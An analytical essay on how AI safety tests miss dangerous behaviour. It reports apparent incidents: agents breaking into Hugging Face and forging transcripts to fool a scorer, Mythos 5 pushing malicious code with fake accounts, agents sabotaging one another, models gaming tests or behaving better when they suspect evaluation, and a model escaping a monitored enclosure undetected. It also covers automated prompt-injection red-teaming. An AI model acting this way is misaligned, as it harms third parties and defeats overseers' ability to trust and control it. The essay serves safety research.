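Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. Activity had fallen by then because a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators don't know why they stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some of the earlier signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI has since admitted that these signs "could have triggered an earlier response", according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

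### What the investigators could not establish

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and a record of over 70,000 messages and files. Nobody could read that much in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they took some time to notice. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

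The transcripts were not fully reliable either. At least 96 of them, about 7 percent, contained entries that agents had falsified while testing ways to fool the scorer. All the forgeries that the investigators found were small and obvious, but they may have missed better ones.

The investigators could not question the research model. Their agreement with OpenAI also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked or how the company had investigated. Anyone who wants to know who at OpenAI saw which warning therefore has to rely mostly on OpenAI. The investigators took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing. Wijk and colleagues also say they were aware, while drafting, that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in.

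### Real people taken for simulations

On 28 July the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. This was the incident mentioned earlier, in which agents with internet access acted against real people. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created several fake accounts to press for its approval. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no harm.

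The testers had switched off some safeguards and had not told the agents what was off limits on the internet, according to the legal news service Out-Law.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined why the model had gone ahead. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had often described the people it was attacking as simulated characters in the exercise, and its reasons were poor. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have such files in their projects.

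The institute's researchers recreated the moment before the attack with simulated tools and changed the notes Mythos 5 worked from. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real outsider, then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue the task. The more pieces they added, the more often it answered that an attack would harm a real person. When they let it continue the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 pieces. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

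Five of the other six models in this comparison also often attacked in situations where they had said an attack would do harm. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

All six of these models could have passed a cheap and convenient test in which the tester describes a situation and asks what would be right. To find the problem, the tester has to give the model a long, difficult job and watch what it does.

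### Agents that sabotaged one another

Most tests give one agent one task. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test in which three copies of the same model worked on the same program. Each had instructions to convert it to a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours for each model.

The agents' instructions contained nothing hostile, but each agent had a job it could not finish while the others were doing theirs. Every model soon assumed that somebody was obstructing it on purpose. The agents shut down one another's programs, locked one another's accounts and planted malicious code that looked like a rival's work.

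With Mythos 5, 98 percent of the episodes ended in a truce, while with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended with one agent forcing the others out or did not end at all. In many of the successful episodes across models, the agents apologised, cleaned up and asked for a human to step in. But in some Mythos 5 episodes, one agent first won by force and then reversed what it had done, so a tester who checked only the final state would have recorded a success and missed the use of force.

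Anthropic built the test because it had seen related behaviour in real use, though someone may well have suggested a similar test earlier that was never run. The experiment can't measure how often such conflicts occur in ordinary work, because Anthropic set up a conflict in every run.

### Human and automated attackers

Testers can have a machine search for problems they haven't thought of. OpenAI has tried this with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides hostile instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as an email or a web page. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained as an attacker against a varied group of other models. OpenAI rewarded the attacker whenever an attack worked and the defenders for resisting attacks and finishing their tasks, so each side had to improve as the other did.

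OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on a copy of a set of scenarios from an earlier public contest. Both separately devised attacks on GPT-5.1. None of the scenarios were used in GPT-Red's training. The people succeeded in 13 percent of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84 percent.

The gap is large, but it may reflect persistence more than ingenuity. OpenAI counts the scenarios in which an attack worked but does not report how many attempts each side made. If two attackers were equally skilled and every attempt had a 2 percent chance of working, one who tried seven times would break 13 percent of the scenarios, and one who tried 91 times would break 84 percent. Defenders still have to worry about the more persistent attacker, since criminals can automate their attacks too.

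OpenAI also doesn't report how many scenarios people broke that GPT-Red didn't. If there were 100 scenarios, people broke 13 and GPT-Red broke 84. If all 13 were among the 84, the people added nothing. If the two sets of successes were unrelated, about two of the 13 would be scenarios where GPT-Red had failed. The number of scenarios that only people broke would be better evidence of whether companies still need human attackers than the two success rates are.

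An early version of GPT-Red does seem to have produced something like a new idea. It found a class of attack that OpenAI calls novel, which worked against GPT-5.1 more than 95 percent of the time. GPT-5.1 was already public, so OpenAI's earlier tests had missed this class of attack.

People still specified what GPT-Red could control in each scenario, perhaps the body of an email, and what would count as a successful attack. GPT-Red can find unexpected ways to make a model leak a file, but it won't report a danger that nobody has defined as a failure.

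OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which now fails against only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Because the same system supplied attacks for both training and testing, this figure may overstate how well the model resists other attacks. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8 percent of "stronger" injections still get through. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 18 of them has about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

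### When the system recognises the test

Guards, unlike a vault, may perform better on the day an inspector visits, and at Y-12 some had seen the questions in advance. Ofria's self-copying programs evolved to pass a test by responding to inputs that differed from those in their normal environment. An AI model may also behave differently in a test it hasn't seen before, because it can often work out from the situation that somebody may be assessing it.

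UK AISI published new evidence of this on 2 December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

Testers therefore can't assume that the model believed that test was real life. If it behaved well, it may be safe, or it may behave well only when it suspects it is being tested. Discarding the runs in which the model was suspicious would not help much, since the other 4 percent are probably unusual in some way.

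But the figure doesn't show that the suspicion changed anything the model did. Nor does it show that the model can tell a test from real work, since some models mention being in a simulation even when they are not. If a model raised the possibility in 96 percent of tests and 90 percent of ordinary jobs, its suspicions would be almost useless for telling the two apart. If that second rate were only 5 percent, the model would be very good at spotting tests.

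The 43 percent that Anthropic reported for the same model is lower because it includes only cases with signs that the suspicion affected a choice. According to cheema, the corresponding figure for Opus 5 was 32 percent.

A more direct approach is to tell the model that it is in a test and see what changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a task designed to tempt a model into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in 7 percent when an added line said that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57 to 53 percent. This was a few days' work on a single artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, tests that Fable 5.2 recognises as tests will make it look more honest than it is.

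A model may also behave worse in a test than it would in real use if it treats the test as a game. Mythos 5 seems to have been more willing to attack the developer because it had convinced itself that he was part of the exercise. The UK researchers advise counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, which is hard to disagree with after the events of July.

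Progress is also hard to judge when models recognise that they are being tested. In the simulated version of the July attack, newer Anthropic models behaved better than Mythos 5. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this comes from better training or from recognising the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute's researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of that part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

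### Dangers found in time

Evaluators have also found dangers they had predicted, sometimes developing faster than they expected. In May 2026, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduced a UK AISI report, based on 25 expert interviews, on how people might lose the ability to audit and monitor AI. UK AISI then tracked the relevant properties in its tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that by December many of these properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

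In one experiment, researchers asked models to try to leave a simulated enclosure while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest enclosure, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models, 凤凰网科技 reports. The model refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated steps.

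Testing has led developers to fix some flaws before release. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol against a new class of attack that GPT-Red had found, and the attack's success rate fell from over 95 percent on GPT-5.1 to under 10 percent. UK AISI's testers have looked for "universal jailbreaks", general ways round a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

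Alarms have worked too. In another of UK AISI's hacking tests, a setup mistake made the task impossible, and the model went as far as trying to reach the test's infrastructure from an outside service in order to cheat. That set off a security alert, and UK AISI reports no damage.

OpenAI paused testing for a few days after the outage of 4 July and dealt with the weakness it had found, but the agents broke into Hugging Face four days after testing restarted. The AI Security Institute paused for longer that summer, after its own incident, and used the time to tighten internet access, add live monitoring and reconsider how it designs tests. Live monitoring doesn't depend on guessing how agents will escape next, so it should also help against escapes unlike those in July.

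In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz asked whether the tests of an earlier Mythos model would have been enough to find a dangerous one. "Up to a point, yes," he answered, because hiding a severe problem from so many different tests would be very difficult. He also warned that looking aligned is different from being aligned, and that the two will keep getting harder to tell apart. Both points seem right. The July incidents involved conspicuous behaviour that testers could see once they looked, so the incidents are little evidence of how well tests would detect a model that was trying to hide something.

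### Few of the misses lacked an idea

The table sorts the misses by what the testers had to go on.

| What the tests missed | What testers knew beforehand | Kind of miss |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between OpenAI's agents | Agents had sent some in May | Accepted, not fully acted on |
| The flaw that let those agents out | OpenAI had just investigated the same service | Looked for and not found |
| Attacks on outsiders in the UK test | Testers had chosen to allow internet access | Accepted, not acted on |
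| Sabotage between Anthropic's agents | Perhaps nothing until it happened in real use | Possibly never conceived |
| The new class of attack on GPT-5.1 | Nothing, if it was as novel as OpenAI says | Never conceived |

The UK row is the most debatable. Anyone would list "an agent misuses the internet" as a danger, and that description is specific enough to suggest live monitoring, which the institute added only afterwards. But the testers may not have imagined a model that attacks a stranger while insisting he is fictional. The second row may also be generous to OpenAI, since a two-day investigation under pressure to restart was a limited search.

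Deployment supplied one of the two ideas that testers seem to have lacked, and an automated search supplied the other.

### Why nobody knows the rate

Nobody can calculate what share of a model's dangerous behaviours its tests fail to reveal, because nobody knows the total. The percentages reported for these incidents measure other things. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, which is how often one model misbehaved on one kind of task.

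Suppose that tests find 20 dangerous behaviours before release and that users report five more over the next year. The tests seem to have missed five out of 25. But if users notice and report only one in ten of the behaviours that the tests missed, the tests missed 50 out of 70.

Nobody has good evidence on how much users notice. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) observes that the industry checks systems almost entirely around release and does little to monitor them in use. A company that does no such monitoring has no findings to report. The incidents described here are public because they happened in tests that kept detailed records and the organisations chose to publish them.

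Planting known cases works for software flaws but is harder with behaviour. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) collects transcripts of models misbehaving so that developers can check whether their monitors detect it. Few of the examples arose naturally, and those that METR prompted are often obvious. Some deliberate underperformance may leave no trace in a transcript. A monitor could therefore catch every planted case and still miss subtler misbehaviour.

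Comparing two teams' findings would not fully solve the problem either, because if a model recognises both teams' tests and behaves well in them, both teams will miss the same bad behaviour.

Better records of real use would help more, but developers have to plan them in advance. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that data on failures, amount of use and conditions of use may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start. Without data on the amount of use, even a complete list of failures could not show whether ten incidents came from a thousand jobs or a billion.

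## Whether the precedents carry over to AI testing

Nobody can calculate how much the tests of AI systems miss, so people often argue from other fields in which defenders were surprised. That argument has four premises:

1. Capable defenders regularly miss attacks that are possible at the time.
2. People who test AI systems are in much the same position as those defenders.
3. The system they test may be better than they are at finding ways to get things done.
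4. With a powerful enough system, a single miss could do harm that nobody can undo.

The conclusion is that passing its tests is weak evidence that such a system is safe. The first three premises are reasons to expect the tests to miss problems. The fourth raises the standard the tests have to meet, though it has no bearing on how good they are. Tests that are adequate for a spreadsheet program may not be good enough for something that could do permanent harm.

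### How regular the misses are

Famous surprises don't show how often defenders fail, so the historical cases can't establish that they fail regularly. Better numbers exist for software. The best of 24 AI searchers found 60 percent of the known flaws in one program, and several scanners together missed a third of those in wolfSSL. Misses at that rate are clearly regular, though many of the flaws were minor and attackers exploit very few.

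There is much less evidence that defenders couldn't have conceived of what they missed. American officials had thought of suicide hijackings, Israel had Hamas's plan, and the types of mistake in EDK II and PHP were familiar. The attack on HAWK comes closest to a new idea, though it may have been known mathematics applied well. The first premise is therefore sound for misses in general, but poorly supported for misses caused by the limits of human imagination, the kind Yudkowsky and Soares worry about.

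### How closely testers resemble earlier defenders

The precedents closely resemble cases where a person misuses an AI system, because in both a human attacker chooses the route. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) say that evaluators must be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. They think this is possible in principle, since evaluators can work with a version that has had no safety training, or train one to bring out a dangerous skill. Evaluators lose this advantage if attackers steal the model or the developer publishes it. In practice, Barnett and Thiergart consider it extremely likely that evaluations overlook important threats or fail to draw out what a system can do.

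Barnett and Thiergart give an example of the second problem. In a test called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of a set of buffer overflows. Project Naptime then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. The original testers had identified the right danger but underestimated it by a factor of 14. Barnett and Thiergart thought later models might need less help of this kind, but called that very uncertain.

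The comparison is looser when the danger is the AI system itself, because the attackers of 1941 and 2001 meant harm and an AI system may not. Yudkowsky answered this objection in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares heads and where Barnett and Thiergart work. In his view, the relevant factor is optimisation, meaning any force that systematically selects for particular outcomes, whether or not anyone is hostile. His example is a system that accepts one-kilobyte inputs. Of about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, perhaps 10¹⁰⁰ make the system misbehave. Someone trying a billion random inputs a second would not hit one of these before the end of the universe, but an intelligent searcher who understands the system may well find one.

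The break-in at Hugging Face fits this account, because the agents attacked the company while trying to pass a test. A lack of hostility is therefore not very reassuring in a system that searches hard for ways to reach its goal. It is more reassuring in a system that searches little, such as one that sorts letters by postcode.

AI testers also have to allow for a system that recognises the test. As Barnett and Thiergart point out, it could deliberately do badly at hacking so that its developers put too little security around it. It could also recognise a "honeypot", a situation in which it could apparently do harm unobserved, so behaving well there wouldn't show that it is safe, although doing harm would show that it is misaligned.

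### Whether the system is the better searcher

*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes agents whose possible strategies people can't hold in their minds. A novice can't do this for a strong chess program's strategies on the board, but can be sure that the program won't knock the board over. In the stronger form, the agent relies on facts that people don't know, so they wouldn't recognise its plan as a good one even if they saw it. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house could have understood a plan to bring in cold river water, but not a sketch of an air conditioner.

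No attacker in the historical cases had methods that its targets couldn't understand. The Japanese navy and al Qaeda used ships, planes and small blades, all familiar to Americans. The precedents therefore can't show how testers would do against a strongly uncontainable system, which could use methods beyond their understanding. At most, the precedents suggest that people who miss plans they could have understood would do worse against such a system.

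Yudkowsky adds that an agent can be unpredictable without being cleverer than people overall, if it searches where people have difficulty looking. Thompson's evolutionary search found its circuit this way, without understanding anything. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might notice biological threats that people miss. Testers often bring out a model's hidden skill by training it on examples, but they can't do this for a kind of attack that nobody has seen, because they have no examples.

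In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano says Yudkowsky is "wildly overconfident" that AI systems will understand many things people don't. He says they might know roughly what people know but work faster and more cheaply. He also argues that in almost every field, checking an idea is much easier than inventing it, so people could judge plans they would never have thought of.

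The HAWK case supports the claim that checking an attack is easier than finding one, since the designers quickly withdrew their scheme over an attack that reviewers had missed. But they had a specific attack to examine. A tester whose tests find nothing has nothing to check, and a system that was hiding a plan would have no reason to reveal it. Christiano answers that training rewards impressive work, which selects against systems that conceal what they can do. That seems a better argument about hidden abilities than about hidden intentions, since a system can do impressive work while concealing its aims.

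The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to comparing AI with unaided people. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. Testers can use AI in their searches too. In the institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they add that fuzzers and similar programs have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years, and that defenders gained from these tools because they had deeper access to their own systems. They concede that the change was rough and that, for a brief period, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

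Narayanan and Kapoor also expected AI to far outperform people at relatively few real-world mental tasks. Searching software for flaws now looks like one of them. More specifically, they predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The persuasion prediction matters a good deal here, because many of the routes that testers would find hardest to list involve talking somebody into something.

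### Whether there would be a second try

After every historical surprise, someone survived to hold an inquiry. By contrast, Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that with AI, "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difficulty in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book. "Before" is the period when an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "After" is when it could. Developers can safely run their tests only Before, but the results have to hold After. They compare this to testing whether a co-worker, Bob, would make a good national dictator by having him play dictator of a town. Bob's good behaviour in the town would be weak evidence of how he would rule a country, because the townspeople could still overpower him.

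Christiano agrees that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but he says people can learn from experiments and failures before it. He thinks the lack of a second try makes the institutional problem vastly harder, because nothing forces a company to solve alignment before building the next system, but that it affects the scientific problem much less.

An alignment researcher goes further in the discussion under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, arguing that in reality there would be many Bobs, each slightly more capable than the last and with slightly more responsibility. The researcher thinks it highly unlikely that all of them would hide their intentions perfectly while still failing at other tasks, and so expects people to see failures of increasing size. One reply is that a gradual approach still ends in conditions that nobody could test. A sceptical commenter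 answers that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so new conditions matter only if they differ in a relevant way.

The disagreement is therefore about whether a realistic chance of taking over is a relevant difference. It is the only difference that matters for Bob, but it isn't relevant for a system with no hidden aims. Tests run Before can't easily tell these two kinds of system apart.

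Nearly every surprise attack came after warnings, which supports those who expect to see failures coming. But officials dismissed most of those warnings or did nothing useful with them, and Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* that warnings don't help people who don't know what to do with them. OpenAI's response to the early messages between its agents is a recent example.

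Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the danger is real enough to plan for. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that more research might show it to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that seemed to have a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until further measurements resolved the question. They also expect organisations to try a system on unimportant work first, and to drop it quickly if it takes orders too literally. This is a good answer to the worry about a clumsy system, but a weak one to the worry about a system that behaves well until it has power, which they regard as an engineering problem.

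*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, rejects the whole category of speculative risk. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares found their thesis unproven, partly because nobody has settled how hard alignment is or whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. That seems fair, but the fourth premise is only that a miss could be irreversible, and even a modest chance of that justifies asking for better evidence than clean test results.

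### What AI testers can do that others couldn't

An AI developer can copy a model and rerun it from the same point a thousand times, changing one sentence in its instructions to see what happens. The US Navy could not experiment on the Japanese fleet this way. Narayanan and Kapoor count being able to examine a system's internals among the defender's "many asymmetric advantages", though they say its value depends on the system's design and how much people invest in the methods. *Giving AIs safe motivations* accepts that nobody can safely test directly whether an AI would go rogue, but argues that studying its behaviour could be very powerful now that AI can do much of the work. GPT-Red's success against GPT-5.1 supports this, although copies of one model tend to search in similar ways.

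Anthropic warns that developers who repeatedly rely on the same tests start to select for models that get past them. For example, a developer might use a test that passes every good model and catches 90 percent of bad ones, and retrain until a model passes. If half of the attempts produce a good model, about 9 percent of the models that pass will be bad. If only one attempt in 20 produces a good model, about two thirds of the models that pass the same test will be bad.

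Developers' biggest advantage may be that they can change the system so that less depends on guessing. In his dialogue, Yudkowsky calls imagining attacks and blocking each one "ordinary paranoia." A programmer who thinks this way and fears that someone will steal a password file encrypts the file and hides the key. A better programmer stores only a scrambled form of each password, which the computer can check but can't turn back into the original, so the system no longer depends on keeping the file secret. For AI, Yudkowsky suggests letting a system use only methods its operators have approved, instead of forbidding the ones they think are dangerous.

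Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences outside the model, such as email filters that catch phishing messages no matter who or what wrote them. They therefore agree with Yudkowsky that safety shouldn't depend on testers foreseeing every route, but the two sides disagree about whether outside barriers would hold against a much stronger system. Christiano sides with Yudkowsky on this, and sees very little chance that people would keep meaningful control once incredibly powerful unaligned systems were running.

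### Ten routes at 90 percent each

Suppose a system has k serious routes to causing harm, and testers catch each one independently with probability 0.9. The chance that they catch all of them is 0.9ᵏ, which is about 0.35 for 10 routes and 0.12 for 20, so in either case they will probably miss at least one. To have a 90 percent chance of catching all 20, they would have to catch each with probability of about 0.995.

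The 0.9 figure is invented and may be too high. The best AI searcher found 60 percent of known flaws, and at that rate the chance of catching all 10 routes is 0.6 percent.

The result changes a lot if the misses are related, or if one barrier lies across many routes.

| Situation | None of 10 left open | None of 20 left open |
|---|---|---|
| Each miss independent | 35% | 12% |
| Testers catch 98% of routes in half of all systems and 82% in the rest | 48% | 34% |
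| Testers catch every route or none | 90% | 90% |
| Independent misses, plus a barrier across 80% of routes that holds 95% of the time | 79% | 63% |

In the first three rows, testers catch 90 percent of routes on average. When their misses are related, they are more likely to catch every route, but they also leave more open on average when they fail. In the third row, one system in ten goes into use with every route open.

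Correlated misses also change the meaning of a clean report. If testers have a one in ten chance of missing each route and the misses are independent, the chance that they find nothing in a system with ten routes is one in ten billion. A clean report would then be excellent evidence that the system has few routes or none. But if testers catch either every route or none, one dangerous system in ten gets a clean report. A system that recognises its tests and behaves well in all of them is much closer to the second case, which is why test recognition is so damaging.

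The barrier in the last row might be a lack of internet access, which blocks even routes that nobody thought of. If it fails, though, all of those routes open at once. Adding more barriers of the same kind helps less than it seems to. In an example from Yudkowsky's dialogue, seven keys are hidden in different places on one disk. If a thief had an independent 10 percent chance of finding each key, the chance of finding all seven would be one in ten million. But a thief who can read the disk directly gets all seven at once, so if there is a 1 percent chance of that, the real risk is about 1 percent.

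The calculation is limited because the number of routes depends on how finely we divide them, and ten close variants of one attack don't give testers ten separate chances to fail. An open route also does no harm until something finds and uses it. Spectre, for example, was open for two decades with hardly any known victims.

In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart argue that regulators should make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their safety claims, and that development should stop if developers can't justify them. The assumed catch rate and the assumption that misses are independent would be good ones to start with.

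### Predictions that could turn out false

None of the precedents involved an AI catastrophe, so we can't use them to estimate how likely one is. But they support some more modest predictions about testing. The cut-offs below are rough judgements.

1. Outsiders will keep finding serious problems in models that passed their tests. For at least half of the leading developers' major models in 2027 and 2028, someone will publicly demonstrate a dangerous ability or behaviour within a year of release that the developer had rated absent or unlikely. If this happens with fewer than one in five, AI testers are doing far better than the record would suggest.
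2. Most of these misses won't involve a new idea. In at least six of the next ten well-documented cases, somebody will have written a warning beforehand that was specific enough to change the tests. To limit hindsight, judges should read each warning alongside the others from the same months. If most of the ten cases had no such warning, the fear about human imagination deserves more weight than the historical cases give it.
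3. A new method will find more than a repeat of the old one. Given equal time and access, a second team with a different model and method will find at least twice as many new serious problems as a team that reruns the developer's own tests. Similar totals would refute this.
4. Testers will do worse on dangers missing from their threat model. If someone secretly trains a mixture of bad behaviours into a model, testers will miss a larger share of the kinds they hadn't listed than of the kinds they had, even when both are equally easy to trigger. Equal shares would mean that a good threat model matters less than most security people believe.
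5. General barriers will cope better with new attacks than specific ones will. Researchers can check this with types of attack that people invent after both defences are in place. A filter trained on known attacks should lose more of its effectiveness than a rule that limits the system to approved actions. If the filter loses no more, the prediction is wrong.
6. Serious failures will have milder forerunners. When a model does serious harm, the developer's records will contain a smaller case of the same behaviour, usually from an earlier model. The researcher with the many Bobs expects this too. Even one serious failure with no forerunner, at a company that kept good records and looked for one, would be strong evidence against that view.
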